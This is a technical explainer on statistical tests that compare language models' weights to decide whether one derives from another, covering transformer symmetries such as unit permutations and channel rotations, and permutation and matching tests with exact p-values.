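# Weight-based tests of whether one AI model derives from another

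## What a lineage test compares and what counts as independent

A large language model is a computer program whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers called weights or parameters. The weights start out random, and training adjusts them until the model predicts text well. Some companies keep their weights private and sell access to the model's answers. Others publish the weights as files that anyone can download, run and train further. Models with published weights, such as Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen, are called open-weight models.

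Many published models therefore descend from other published models, and their parentage is often undocumented. Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, lets uploaders name the model theirs was built on, but the field is optional and nobody verifies it. Bin Adil and Aamir (2026), in *modelDNA*, report that over 60% of the models there document no parentage. A lineage test tries to fill this gap by comparing two models' weights to decide whether the models are independent, meaning that their training began from separately drawn random numbers. Comparing cryptographic hashes (short codes computed from the files) would identify only exact copies. As Thakur and Khoury (2026) point out in *Training Leaves Traces*, a hash stops matching after any change to the weights, and even light further training changes them.

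### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all the models at issue are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each token in a table called the embedding matrix. This matrix has one row per token in the vocabulary and *d* columns, where *d* is the length of the vectors. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) part, and each part adds its result to its input.

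Attention moves information between tokens using four matrices per layer: query (Q), key (K), value (V) and output (O). The match between one token's query vector and an earlier token's key vector sets how much of the earlier token's value vector reaches the later token. The output matrix then maps the result back into the space of the layer's vectors.

The MLP works on one token's vector *x* at a time. Most current models use a gated MLP, which has a gate matrix *G*, an up matrix *U* and a down matrix *D*:

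MLP(*x*) = *D*(σ(*Gx*) ⊙ *Ux*)

Here σ is a fixed function that acts on each number separately, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. *G* and *U* expand the vector from *d* entries to a larger number *h*, and *D* brings it back to *d*. Each of the *h* entries is a hidden unit. Row 17 of *G*, row 17 of *U* and column 17 of *D* hold the weights for hidden unit 17. The numbering is arbitrary, because the model would behave identically with its units in another order.

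Before each part of a layer, a normalization step rescales the vector and multiplies each entry by a learned number called its gain. After the last layer, a final matrix turns the vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The model then converts these scores into probabilities for the next token.

The pieces differ greatly in size. Llama 3.1 8B, a mid-sized model from Meta, has 32 layers, with *d* = 4,096 and *h* = 14,336. Each MLP matrix in one layer holds about 59 million numbers. Together, the MLP matrices hold about 5.6 billion of the model's 8 billion weights, so a test that uses only these matrices still covers most of the model. One set of gains holds only 4,096 numbers, so a test limited to gains covers almost none of it.

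### How one model comes from another

The lightest way to derive one model from another is fine-tuning, which trains existing weights a little further, often to make the model follow instructions. Vicuna 7B v1.5, for example, is a fine-tuned Llama 2 7B. Continued pretraining is the same process on a much larger scale, sometimes with trillions of additional tokens. The mathematics model Llemma, which descends from Llama 2 by way of Code Llama, was trained on 750 billion tokens beyond Llama 2, or 37.5% as many as Llama 2 itself was trained on. More recently, Cursor, which makes programming tools, took Kimi K2.5, an open model with 1.04 trillion parameters, trained it further on mostly code, and then applied reinforcement learning on coding tasks (*Composer 2 Technical Report*, 2026). There is no sharp line between fine-tuning and continued pretraining, but the amount of extra training matters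 to a tester because more training moves the weights further from where they began.

Other ways of deriving a model, such as pruning, change its shape. Pruning removes layers or units to make a smaller model. Meta's *Llama 3.2* (2024) describes pruning Llama 3.1 8B to make models of 3 and 1 billion parameters. The 3B model has 28 layers instead of the parent's 32, vectors of 3,072 entries instead of 4,096, and 8,192 hidden units per layer instead of 14,336.

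Upcycling, by contrast, starts a larger model from a smaller one. The larger model is often a mixture of experts, in which each layer holds many small MLPs and only a few run for each token. Qwen, Alibaba's model team, found it inefficient to train such a model from scratch and instead converted its existing Qwen-1.8B into Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B, which has 14.3 billion parameters according to its model card. A developer can also enlarge a model by repeating layers. SOLAR-10.7B consists of the first 24 layers of the 32-layer Mistral 7B followed by its last 24, so the middle 16 occur twice.

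Merging combines the weights of several models, usually by averaging them number by number. The "model soups" that Mitchell Wortsman and colleagues described in 2022 are averages of several fine-tuned copies of one pretrained model. A merged model has more than one parent, so Thakur and Khoury speak of partial lineage.

Finally, a developer can take individual components from one model and build a different model around them. StripedHyena-Nous-7B is a hybrid that replaces some of the usual parts of a transformer with another design, but some of its layers come from Mistral 7B. A yes-or-no verdict on the whole model would not show which components the two models share.

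### The null hypothesis

A statistical test starts from an assumption, the null hypothesis, and measures how badly the evidence fits it. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) gives the clearest statement of the null hypothesis for lineage tests. It is that the weights of two trained models, θ₁ and θ₂, are statistically independent, meaning that knowing one set of weights gives no information about the other.

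Zhu and colleagues treat only the starting weights as random. Everything else about training (the data, its order, the optimizer, even the random choices made along the way) is part of a fixed procedure *A* that turns starting weights into final ones. The first model is *A*₁ applied to one random start, and the second is *A*₂ applied to another. If the two starts are drawn independently, the final weights are also independent, because applying a fixed procedure to each start separately cannot make the results dependent.

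Two models trained on exactly the same data still count as independent. The shared data can make them similar, perhaps very similar, but it doesn't link their random starts. In the same way, two dice loaded alike agree more often than fair dice would, but each throw still carries no information about the other. A sound lineage test has to compare the similarity it finds with the similarity that shared training data would produce anyway.

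In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a "teacher". If the student began from its own random weights, Zhu and colleagues also class the pair as independent, and Thakur and Khoury do so even when the student mimics its teacher perfectly. Taken literally, the formula fits this case poorly, because the student's training depends on the teacher's outputs, which depend on the teacher's random start. The classification still holds for tests based on the order of hidden units, because reordering the teacher's units leaves its outputs unchanged, so the student cannot have learned that order from them.

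Meta made Llama 3.2 1B by pruning Llama 3.1 8B and then training the smaller model to match the output probabilities of both Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.1 70B. The 1B model therefore inherited weights from the 8B model but was only distilled from the 70B model. A correct test links it to the 8B model, and does not link it to the 70B model if Meta drew that model's starting weights separately.

Two models that started from the same random weights are not independent, even if their developers used different data and neither ever saw the other's finished model. Models start from the same weights when they have the same shape and are initialized with the same software and the same seed, the number that fixes a computer's supposedly random draws. Zhang and Goldstein (2026), in *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology*, also count two models as related if they share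 an initialization, but not if they share only data, however much. The discussion of lookalike models below covers how often separate developers share starting weights by accident.

Rejecting the null hypothesis of independence does not show that one model derives from the other, because two models fine-tuned from a common ancestor are also dependent. When one model does derive from the other, neither Zhu and colleagues nor Thakur and Khoury can tell the direction of descent from their test results alone.

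In ordinary speech, a company that trained its model on millions of a rival's answers has copied something, and a licence or contract may forbid it, but a lineage test will rightly report the models as independent. A model can also be derived from another with permission. Composer 2 is indisputably derived from Kimi K2.5, but Kimi's developer congratulated Cursor on the launch and described the arrangement as an "authorized commercial partnership", in a post that Willison (2026) reproduces. A lineage test can show where a model's weights came from, but whether anyone did wrong depends on permissions, which the weights do not record.

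### P-values and the two kinds of error

The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the null hypothesis is true. For example, if only 1 in 100 independent pairs of models would have a similarity score at least as high as the tested pair's, the p-value is 0.01.

A tester could call a pair related whenever the p-value is 0.01 or less. Applied to 200 independent pairs and 100 related ones, this rule will flag about 2 of the independent pairs by chance, which is a false-positive rate of 1%. If it also flags 90 of the related pairs, its true-positive rate, or power, is 90%. The rule will then have flagged about 92 pairs in total, about 2 of them wrongly.

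If only 2 of the pairs had been related, and the rule had detected both, half of the 4 flagged pairs would have been independent. The chance that two models are independent also depends on how common related pairs are, so a p-value of 0.01 does not mean that this chance is 1%.

Zhu and colleagues note that when p-values are exact, a tester can control the false-positive rate by choosing the threshold. A similarity score alone doesn't allow this. A cosine similarity of 0.3 between two weight matrices could be strong evidence of derivation or could be common among unrelated models, and a tester can only find out by comparing it with scores from pairs known to be independent.

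A large p-value does not establish independence, because the test may lack power. When Zhu and colleagues compared the first layers of StripedHyena and Mistral 7B, they obtained a p-value of about 10⁻¹⁸⁹ for the query matrices, which practically rules out coincidence. The gate matrices gave 0.517, a typical value for unrelated matrices, but this does not prove that they are unrelated.

### Why outputs are a poor guide

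Comparing weights in this way is passive, meaning that it requires no preparation by the original developer. With watermarks and planted fingerprints, the developer must insert a secret signal before release, for instance by fine-tuning the model to give a particular response to a secret string. A third family of methods compares only what models write, so it also works on models whose weights are private. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) describes two of these methods, Model Provenance Testing and PhyloLM. PhyloLM builds a family tree from the similarity of generated text.

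Outputs alone may not show whether one model derives from another, even though a derived model would be expected to sound like its parent. Zhu and colleagues ran Llama 2 7B and other models of the same architecture on Wikipedia text and compared their next-token probabilities using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. For distributions *P* and *Q* with average *M*, it is the mean of the divergence of *P* from *M* and that of *Q* from *M*, and it equals zero only when *P* and *Q* are identical. The table lists eight of these comparisons on a logarithmic scale, from most to least similar.

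| Model compared with Llama 2 7B | True relation | Log divergence |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B (first generation) | independent | −11.10 |
| Vicuna 7B v1.5 | derived | −10.87 |
| Amber | independent | −10.69 |
| Code Llama 7B | derived | −10.62 |
| Vicuna 7B v1.1 | independent | −10.40 |
| Orca 2 7B | derived | −10.34 |
| Llemma 7B | derived | −10.24 |
| OpenLLaMA 7B | independent | −8.38 |

Code Llama started from Llama 2's weights, yet its outputs differ more from Llama 2's than do those of Amber or the first LLaMA, which both started from their own random weights. No threshold on output difference therefore separates derived models from independent ones. A threshold loose enough to flag all four derived models also flags three of the four independent ones, and one strict enough to flag no independent models flags no derived ones either. The paper's weight-based tests classified all eight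 pairs correctly.

Any two good models of English approximate the same thing, so they assign similar probabilities to the next word of an encyclopedia article whether or not their weights share an origin. Zhang and Goldstein cite later work in which models of different origin gave nearly identical answers to many open-ended prompts. Further training on code moves a model's predictions away from its parent's but leaves much of the weight structure in place.

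That is a stronger objection to using general resemblance as evidence than to output tests as a whole. Zhang and Goldstein also recount a dispute over two models, Llama3-V and MiniCPM, in which investigators asked about rare oracle bone inscriptions, an ancient form of Chinese writing. Unrelated models are unlikely to share the ability to read these. But such a test works only if the original model has a suitable oddity and someone knows to ask about it. Even then, a positive result may come from shared training data rather than shared weights.

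## Changes to weights that leave behaviour unchanged

The obvious way to compare two models of the same shape is to subtract one set of weights from the other and see how much remains. Cosine similarity instead treats each set of weights as one long vector and measures the angle between the two. It equals 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. Both methods compare weights position by position, so they work only if each position has the same role in both models, which is often not the case in transformers.

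### Swapping two hidden units

Consider a gated MLP with two inputs, two hidden units and two outputs. To keep the arithmetic simple, σ here turns negative numbers into zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. The table shows the MLP's weights next to those of a copy with the two hidden units swapped.

| Weights | Original | Copy with units swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Rows of *G* | (1, 2) and (2, −1) | (2, −1) and (1, 2) |
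| Rows of *U* | (3, 1) and (1, −3) | (1, −3) and (3, 1) |
| Columns of *D* | (1, 1) and (1, −1) | (1, −1) and (1, 1) |

For the input *x* = (1, 1), the original has *Gx* = (3, 1) and *Ux* = (4, −2), so its hidden values are 3 × 4 = 12 and 1 × (−2) = −2, and its output is 12 × (1, 1) − 2 × (1, −1) = (10, 14). The copy has *Gx* = (1, 3) and *Ux* = (−2, 4), so its hidden values are −2 and 12, and its output is −2 × (1, −1) + 12 × (1, 1) = (10, 14). For every input, the copy adds the same two terms as the original in the opposite order, so the outputs are equal.

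The two models do exactly the same thing, but the cosine similarity of their two sets of twelve weights is 0. The Euclidean distance between the sets (the square root of the summed squared differences) is about 8.2, which is more than the length of either set, about 5.8.

Shuffling the rows of a large layer makes it look unrelated to the original when the two are compared row by row, because two random vectors with 4,096 entries usually have a cosine similarity within 0.03 of zero. The 14,336 hidden units in one layer of Llama 3.1 8B can be ordered in more than 10^53,000 ways.

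Another weakness of distance is that it depends on how large the weights are. Two independent models with small weights can be closer to each other than a parent with large weights is to its child after long training. Zhu and colleagues cite earlier work that found larger distances between some related models than between some independent ones.

Raw cosine similarity also does poorly on published models whose weights nobody has deliberately shuffled. *AWM* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested it on 60 related and 90 independent pairs. At a false-positive rate of 1%, cosine similarity detected 43% of the related pairs. It detected 90% of the models derived by reinforcement learning, which tends to change weights only slightly, but only 10% of the pruned models and none of the upcycled ones.

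### Hidden units and channels

A change to the weights that leaves the output the same for every input is called a symmetry of the model. To write the swap in general form, let π be a permutation matrix, which reorders the entries of any vector it multiplies, and let πᵀ be the matrix that undoes it. The symmetry is then

*G* → π*G*,  *U* → π*U*,  *D* → *D*πᵀ

Both σ and ⊙ act on each entry separately, so they preserve the new order, and *D*πᵀ restores the original one. Each layer can have its own π. Multiplying a row of *U* by any nonzero number and dividing the matching column of *D* by the same number also leaves the output unchanged, because *Ux* does not go through σ.

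The vector that travels from layer to layer has *d* entries, called channels. Each part of a layer adds its result to this vector, so a channel keeps its place through the whole model. Anyone who reorders the channels must therefore use the same order everywhere. Let *R* be the change to the channels, *E* the embedding matrix and *F* the final matrix, both with one row per token. The weights then change as follows:

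*E* → *ER*,  *F* → *FR*

*Q*, *K*, *V*, *G*, *U* → *QR*, *KR*, *VR*, *GR*, *UR*

*O*, *D* → *R*ᵀ*O*, *R*ᵀ*D*

The matrices in the second line read from the channels, and *R* cancels the change in their inputs. The matrices in the third line write to the channels, so their outputs must change in the same way as the channels.

If *R* is a permutation, each normalization gain moves with its channel. *R* can also flip the sign of a channel throughout the model without changing the gains. Multiplying *E* and every *O* and *D* by the same positive number *c* makes the travelling vector *c* times as long, but the normalization step divides by the vector's size, so *c* cancels before the vector reaches the next matrix. The division includes a tiny constant to prevent division by zero, and this constant must be multiplied by *c*² for an exact match.

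Finally, *R* can be a rotation, which mixes channels. A new channel might be 0.6 times one old channel plus 0.8 times another. Most current models use RMSNorm, a normalization that divides a vector by its root-mean-square size. A rotation does not change that size, so rotating before the division gives the same result as rotating after it. *SliceGPT* (Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues, 2024) proved that any orthogonal *R* leaves a transformer's output unchanged if its normalization steps have no gains.

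*SliceGPT* (2024) makes models smaller by rotating the channels so that the least important directions come last, then deleting those directions. It removed up to 25% of the parameters of Llama 2 70B while keeping 99% of its performance on standard tasks. *QuaRot* (2024) uses rotations to run models with 4-bit numbers. Rotated weights can come from ordinary engineering, so finding them does not show that anyone meant to hide a model's origin.

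LayerNorm, an older form of normalization, also subtracts the average of the channels. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that this singles out the direction in which all channels are equal, so a general rotation no longer leaves the model's behaviour unchanged. Ashkboos and colleagues avoid this problem by first moving the subtraction into the preceding matrices.

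### Rotations inside attention heads

Attention splits its query, key and value vectors into slices called heads, which work separately. Let *Q*, *K*, *V* and *O* now stand for one head's share of each matrix. A head only forms weighted sums of value vectors, so replacing *V* with *HV* and *O* with *OH*⁻¹ leaves the model's output unchanged for any invertible matrix *H*, including any rotation.

Queries and keys have less freedom. The match between tokens *x* and *y* is the dot product of *Qx* and *Ky*, and rotating both vectors in the same way leaves it unchanged. But most current models use rotary position encoding (RoPE) to encode word order. It groups the entries of each query and key into pairs and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position, with different pairs rotating at different rates.

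An extra rotation of the queries and keys must be compatible with these turns to preserve the match. Zeng and colleagues show that each pair of entries can turn by its own additional angle, because two turns in the same plane give the same result in either order. A rotation that mixes pairs with different speeds would generally alter the match. A head with 128 entries therefore has 64 free angles, compared with 8,128 for an unrestricted rotation.

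Zhang and Goldstein allow only sign changes here because their list must also work for models that normalize queries and keys before RoPE. That normalization can have gains too, and a general rotation would mix entries with different gains. Under RoPE, both members of a pair must change sign together, which amounts to a half-turn, because flipping only one would reverse the direction in which the pair rotates.

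Whole attention heads can also be reordered within a layer. In many models, several query heads share one key head and one value head, and each such group has to stay together. All these changes can differ from layer to layer, but they seem rare in practice. Zhang and Goldstein report that almost no real models show them, and that none of the models in the benchmark they used do.

### Why two papers give different lists

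The two papers also seem to disagree about which transformations of the channels to allow. In Theorem 4.3, Zeng and colleagues allow the embedding matrix to change only by a scale factor, a permutation and sign flips, and they argue in their appendix that other orthogonal transformations generally fail to pass through RMSNorm. Zhang and Goldstein's method, MDIR, allows any orthogonal matrix.

The difference comes from the gains. Let Γ be the matrix with the gains on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and let *n* be the vector after division by its size. The gate matrix computes *G*Γ*n*. Zeng and colleagues keep the gains as a separate step, so a rotated model needs new gains equal to *R*ᵀΓ*R*. This matrix must also be diagonal, because each gain acts on only one channel. If two channels have gains of 1 and 3, and *R* is a rotation by 45 degrees, then *R*ᵀΓ*R* has the rows (2, 1) and (1, 2).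 The off-diagonal entries mix the two channels, which separate gains cannot do.

But the gains can be folded into the matrices that read from the channels without changing the output. Folding replaces *G* with *G*Γ, does the same for the other matrices, including *F*, and sets every gain to 1. A rotation then turns *n* into *R*ᵀ*n* and *G*Γ into *G*Γ*R*, and their product is still *G*Γ*n*. This works because a full matrix can represent the mixing of channels, which a list of gains cannot. Zhang and Goldstein write RMSNorm without gains, which amounts to folding them in first. Ashkboos and colleagues and *QuaRot* both include folding as a routine step.

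*KroQuant* (2026) reports a numerical check with a random rotation of 64 channels. With plain RMSNorm, rotating before normalization and rotating after it gave results that agreed to within 0.0000017, which is rounding error. When RMSNorm had a separate scale for each channel, the errors were large enough to change the result.

Both lists are therefore right about the operation they describe, but the longer one better shows how someone could disguise a model. Folding takes no training, and the gains of 1 that it leaves behind are easy to hide by choosing any new nonzero gains and dividing the columns of the next matrices by them. Zhu and colleagues include both rotations and replaced gains among their six output-preserving changes. AWM undoes only permutations and sign flips of the channels, so it could miss a deliberately rotated copy.

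### Why an arbitrary order is evidence

These symmetries make models harder to compare, but they also provide the evidence that lineage tests use. Before training, the software draws the weights of every hidden unit from the same distribution, so all orders of the units are equally likely.

Training preserves that accident. With θ⁰ for the starting weights and *A* again for the training procedure, Zhu and colleagues call training equivariant under a permutation π if

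π(*A*(θ⁰)) = *A*(π(θ⁰))

Reordering the hidden units before training gives the same final model as reordering them afterwards. Training treats every order the same way, so the final order is as random as the initial order.

A derived model starts with its parent's weights, so its units start in the same order. Further training may change what unit 17 responds to, but moving its role to position 18 would mean rewriting all the weights of both units without improving the model's predictions. An independent model has its own order. If a tester pairs each of its units with the most similar unit of another model, the unit numbers should match only by chance. The probability that all 14,336 units in a layer match is below 1 in 10^53,000, even if the two models shared training data.

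A similar argument applies to rotations, which can be arbitrarily small. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, a measure of the model's errors. Rotating all the channels slightly leaves the output, and therefore the loss, unchanged. The gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest, then has no component along the rotation, so a small step against the gradient does not push the model in that direction. Zhang and Goldstein infer that a derived model's channels keep roughly the same orientation as its parent's.

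One of their experiments suggests that this orientation is hard to lose. They took Qwen2.5-0.5B, which has 896 channels, replaced its embedding matrix with an all-zero one for a different vocabulary, and trained the model on 12 billion tokens. The new embeddings inherited nothing directly, but the remaining layers still relied on the original channel order, so training restored it. After 1.64 billion tokens, 110 channels of the new embedding matrix matched the same channels of the original. After 3.28 billion tokens 828 matched, and after 4.82 billion all 896 did.

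### Where the argument is exact

Under the usual training methods, equivariance to permutations is exact apart from rounding. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) moves each weight by a fixed multiple of its gradient. Adam keeps running averages of each weight's gradient and squared gradient, and divides the first by the square root of the second. Both apply the same rule to every weight, so reordering the weights only reorders the updates. *Why Do You Grok?* (2024) extends the argument to weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights and is part of AdamW, the variant of Adam common in language-model training. Equivariance also holds for sign flips, since squaring the gradient removes its sign.

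Zhu and colleagues name two exceptions. One is a procedure that gives each hidden unit a different learning rate based on its number. The other is dropout, which switches off random units during training. Dropout treats units differently for any given set of random choices, but the symmetry holds when the choices are treated as random. Developers of language models rarely use dropout now.

SGD is equivariant under rotations, but Adam is not, because it divides each coordinate of its step by that coordinate's gradient scale, which depends on the choice of axes. On its first step, Adam moves every weight with a nonzero gradient by almost the same amount. If the gradient is (1, 0), the step is proportional to (1, 0). Turning the axes by 45 degrees changes the gradient's coordinates to (0.71, 0.71), and Adam's step is then proportional to (1, 1), which is about 1.4 times as long. *Optimization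 Geometry of Equivalent Brownian RKHS Representations* (2026) uses this first step to prove that Adam is equivariant under no orthogonal transformations except permutations combined with sign flips.

*The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (2026) describes a small matrix-fitting task with fixed data and a fixed starting point. Reordering the coordinates and flipping their signs left Adam's answer unchanged up to rounding, while a general rotation changed it by about a third of its size. This shows that Adam's path depends on the axes, but not that a derived model loses its parent's orientation, which is what matters for detecting descent. Zhang and Goldstein concede that AdamW is hard to analyse and rely instead on their method's strong results for models trained with it on trillions of further tokens.

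Separate gains are another reason to treat the rotation argument as approximate. When the gains differ, the change that preserves the output is no longer a plain rotation of the stored weights, so even SGD is no longer exactly equivariant. Rotations also require more specific starting weights. According to *On the non-universality of deep learning* (2022), permutations require only that the starting weights be drawn independently from one distribution, while sign flips also require that distribution to be symmetric, and rotations require it to be Gaussian (a bell curve).

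The order of hidden units is therefore the firmer basis for an exact p-value. However, anyone can easily destroy that order by shuffling the units after training, without changing the model's behaviour.

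## A permutation test with exact p-values

The order of a model's hidden units is arbitrary and comes from its random initialization, so a tester can shuffle that order to find out how similar two models would look by chance. Zhu and colleagues built a test on this idea for pairs of models with the same shape. They call this the constrained setting because the p-values are exact only under some assumptions about how one model's developer trained it.

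### Ranking a model among its shuffled copies

The basic procedure, PERMTEST, needs two sets of weights, θ₁ and θ₂, a measure of similarity, and a number of copies *T*. It works as follows:

1. Compute the similarity between θ₁ and θ₂.
2. Shuffle the hidden units of θ₁ at random, which gives a copy that behaves identically, and compute the copy's similarity to θ₂.
3. Repeat step 2 with a fresh shuffle each time until there are *T* copies.
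4. Count the copies that are more similar to θ₂ than the real θ₁ is, breaking ties at random. If there are *b* of them, the p-value is (*b* + 1)/(*T* + 1).

Zhu and colleagues ran PERMTEST with 99 shuffled copies of Llama 2 7B, measuring similarity by the Euclidean distance between the weights, summed over layers. In each copy, they shuffled the channels as well as the hidden units, using one channel order for the whole model. When they compared Llama 2 with OpenLLaMA 7B, an independent model, 25 of the 99 copies were closer to OpenLLaMA than the real Llama 2 was, so the p-value was 0.26. When they compared it with Vicuna 7B v1.5, which derives from Llama 2, no copy was closer than the real model, so the p-value was 0.01.

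PERMTEST gives valid p-values with any measure of similarity, but a poor measure will miss related models. A measure based only on outputs is useless here because shuffling does not change a model's outputs. Every copy ties with the real model, so the p-value is a random number. This is why the comparison of next-token probabilities described earlier has no p-values.

### Why the p-value is exact

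Theorem 1 of the paper assumes that all orders of the hidden units are equally likely in the starting weights of θ₁, that the training of θ₁ is equivariant (shuffling before training has the same effect as shuffling afterwards), and that θ₂ is independent of θ₁. Under these assumptions, the p-value is equally likely to be any of the values 1/(*T* + 1), 2/(*T* + 1), …, 1. With *T* = 99 copies, independent models have exactly a 1% chance of a p-value of 0.01 and a 5% chance of one no higher than 0.05.

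The developer of θ₁ was just as likely to draw the same starting weights in a different order. By equivariance, training would then have produced one of the shuffled copies that PERMTEST makes, so each copy was as likely an outcome as θ₁ itself.

Nothing in the weights of the real model and its 99 copies shows which one is real. The 100 models are therefore exchangeable, meaning that swapping their labels does not change any probabilities. An independent θ₂ does not help identify the real model either, so the real model is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when all of them are ranked by similarity to θ₂.

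The proof needs only exchangeability, so it holds even though the copies contain the same numbers and are therefore not independent of one another. Shuffling takes little compute because it avoids training θ₁ again from 99 new random starts, which would be the direct way to find out how similar independent models tend to be.

The proof also makes no assumption about training data. The shuffled copies of θ₁ contain the same units in other positions, so any resemblance from shared data gives θ₁ itself no advantage over them. The result of a control experiment with two OLMo models trained on the same data, described in a later section, is consistent with this.

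### The smallest possible p-value

Adding 1 to both numbers in (*b* + 1)/(*T* + 1) counts the real model along with the copies. If none of the 99 copies is as close as the real model, the p-value is therefore 1/100 rather than zero.

*Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero* (Phipson and Smyth, 2010) answers this for genetics, where permutation tests are common. If the null hypothesis is true, the real result still comes first by chance with probability 1/(*T* + 1). A p-value of zero would mean that this cannot happen. In the paper's example, a researcher tests 30,000 genes with 1,000 shuffles each. Even if no gene has any effect, about 30 of them will get a p-value of zero, and no correction for the number of tests can change a zero. Someone who compared 30,000 unrelated pairs of models in this way would make about 30 false accusations, each of them apparently certain.

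The extra 1 counts the real arrangement among the possible ones. *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) proves that the formula is exact when the shuffles all give different arrangements. PERMTEST can draw the same shuffle twice, but its random tie-breaking keeps the p-value exact in that case too. Someone who reimplements the test from the pseudocode in the preprint by Zhu and colleagues could get a p-value of zero, because the pseudocode ends by subtracting the rank from 1. The formula above never gives zero, and it is consistent with Theorem 1 and the published results.

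With 99 copies, the p-value can't be lower than 0.01, however closely related the models are. A p-value of 0.01 is weak evidence when a tester compares many pairs of models. To get a p-value of one in a million, the tester would need at least 999,999 copies and would have to recompute a distance over nearly 7 billion weights for each one.

### Why ranking rescues Euclidean distance

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2024) had earlier rejected this distance as evidence in *Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*. They measured the average distance per layer between Llama 2 7B and 14 other models. Three models they classed as unrelated were 115 to 145 away. Most of the derived models were closer, such as Vicuna 7B v1.5 at about 4 and Code Llama at 93, but Llemma was 189 away. Any threshold loose enough to include Llemma would also include all three unrelated models, and they concluded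 that comparing parameters directly is "not feasible".

Their case against a fixed threshold depends on one model out of eleven, Llemma, since a threshold of 100 would have classified the other ten correctly. But Llemma is a real counterexample, and it is the kind of heavily retrained model a lineage test should detect. PERMTEST uses the same kind of distance and gives Llemma the lowest p-value it can.

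Simple algebra explains the difference. If *a* and *b* are the two models' weights, written as long vectors, then

‖*a* − *b*‖² = ‖*a*‖² + ‖*b*‖² − 2 *a*·*b*

Here ‖*a*‖ is the length of *a*, and *a*·*b* is the dot product, which measures how well the two sets of weights line up position by position. Shuffling *a* changes the dot product but not the lengths, so the lengths, which make raw distance unreliable, don't affect the ranking.

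Suppose a parent's weights have length 10, and long training has given its child weights of length 18. If their dot product is 60, the distance between them is √(100 + 324 − 120), or about 17.4. An unrelated model whose weights have length 10 and a dot product with the parent near zero is only about 14.1 from the parent, so it looks like the closer relative by raw distance. But shuffling the parent brings its dot product with the child down to about zero and raises the distance to about 20.6, so the real parent is clearly closer to the child than its shuffled copies are. Shuffling hardly changes the parent's distance from the unrelated model. Zhu and colleagues hypothesize something similar, that PERMTEST in effect standardizes the raw distances.

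### Matching the units instead of shuffling them

Zhu and colleagues also designed a faster test to get much smaller p-values without making millions of copies. It pairs the hidden units of the two models by similarity and checks whether the paired units have similar numbers.

The pairing procedure, MATCH, takes one matrix from the same layer of each model, usually the up matrix *U*, in which each row belongs to one hidden unit. It computes the cosine similarity between every row of one matrix and every row of the other. A Llama 7B model has 11,008 hidden units per layer, so each layer gives about 121 million similarities. An assignment algorithm then pairs the units of the two models one-to-one to maximize the total similarity.

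Here is an example with three units per model:

| | Unit 1 of model B | Unit 2 of model B | Unit 3 of model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 of model A | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Unit 2 of model A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Unit 3 of model A | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |

Units 1 and 2 of model A are both most similar to unit 1 of model B, but only one of them can be paired with it. The best assignment pairs A's unit 1 with B's unit 2, A's unit 2 with B's unit 1, and A's unit 3 with B's unit 3, for a total of 1.9. Pairing units with the same number would give 1.3.

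The next step measures how close the matching is to the identity order, in which unit 1 goes with unit 1, unit 2 with unit 2, and so on. The measure is Spearman's rank correlation:

*r* = 1 − 6 Σ(π(*i*) − *i*)² / (*h*(*h*² − 1))

*h* is the number of hidden units, and π(*i*) is the index of unit *i*'s partner. If every unit has the same index as its partner, *r* is 1, and if the matching is random, *r* is usually close to 0. In the example, two units are each off by one place, so *r* = 1 − 12/24 = 0.5.

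PERMTEST needs copies because nobody knows in advance how similar two particular models would look by chance. Matching avoids this problem. According to Theorem 2, if the models are independent and one of them meets the earlier assumptions, every possible matching is equally likely. The proof is short: shuffling the units of θ₁ shuffles the matching in the same way, and all orders of θ₁ were equally likely to begin with. Chance therefore produces the same spread of correlations for every pair of models with *h* hidden units, and a standard formula can turn *r* into a p-value:

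*t* = *r* √((*h* − 2)/(1 − *r*²))

The p-value is the probability of drawing a value greater than *t* from Student's t-distribution, a bell-shaped curve used in many statistical tests. The curve's parameter, called degrees of freedom, is *h* − 2.

With 11,008 hidden units, even a weak correlation is strong evidence. If *r* is 0.05, then *t* is 0.05 × √(11,006/0.9975), or about 5.25, and the p-value is about 8 × 10⁻⁸. A correlation of this size would arise if about 550 units (5%) matched their own numbers and the rest matched at random. Further training could therefore scramble most of a layer and still leave clear evidence of its origin.

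The t-distribution gives only an approximate p-value. In the three-unit example, half of the six possible matchings have a correlation of at least 0.5, so the exact p-value is 0.5, but the formula gives 0.33. With thousands of units, the error is negligible at ordinary thresholds. It may matter more for extremely small p-values, so the exponent in a result like 10⁻¹⁸⁹ is unreliable.

Zhu and colleagues also ran the test on activations, the values that hidden units take while a model runs. They fed both models the same sequences of random tokens, recorded each unit's activations, and matched units with similar activations. This version is valid for any input text, because shuffling the units shuffles their activations in the same way.

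### Combining the layers

A Llama 7B model has 32 layers, and each one gives its own p-value. Fisher's method combines them by adding up their logarithms:

*X* = −2 (ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*₃₂)

If the models are independent, *X* follows a chi-squared distribution with 64 degrees of freedom, two for each layer, so its mean is 64. Small p-values make *X* larger. The combined p-value is the probability that independent models would give a value at least as large as the observed *X*. For example, if every layer had a p-value of 0.1, no single layer would be strong evidence of derivation, but *X* would be about 147 and the combined p-value would be about 2 × 10⁻⁸.

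This works only if the layers provide separate evidence. Theorem 3 proves that they do, because shuffling the units of one layer does not change any other layer. If the models are independent, a chance match in layer 5 does not make a match in layer 6 more likely.

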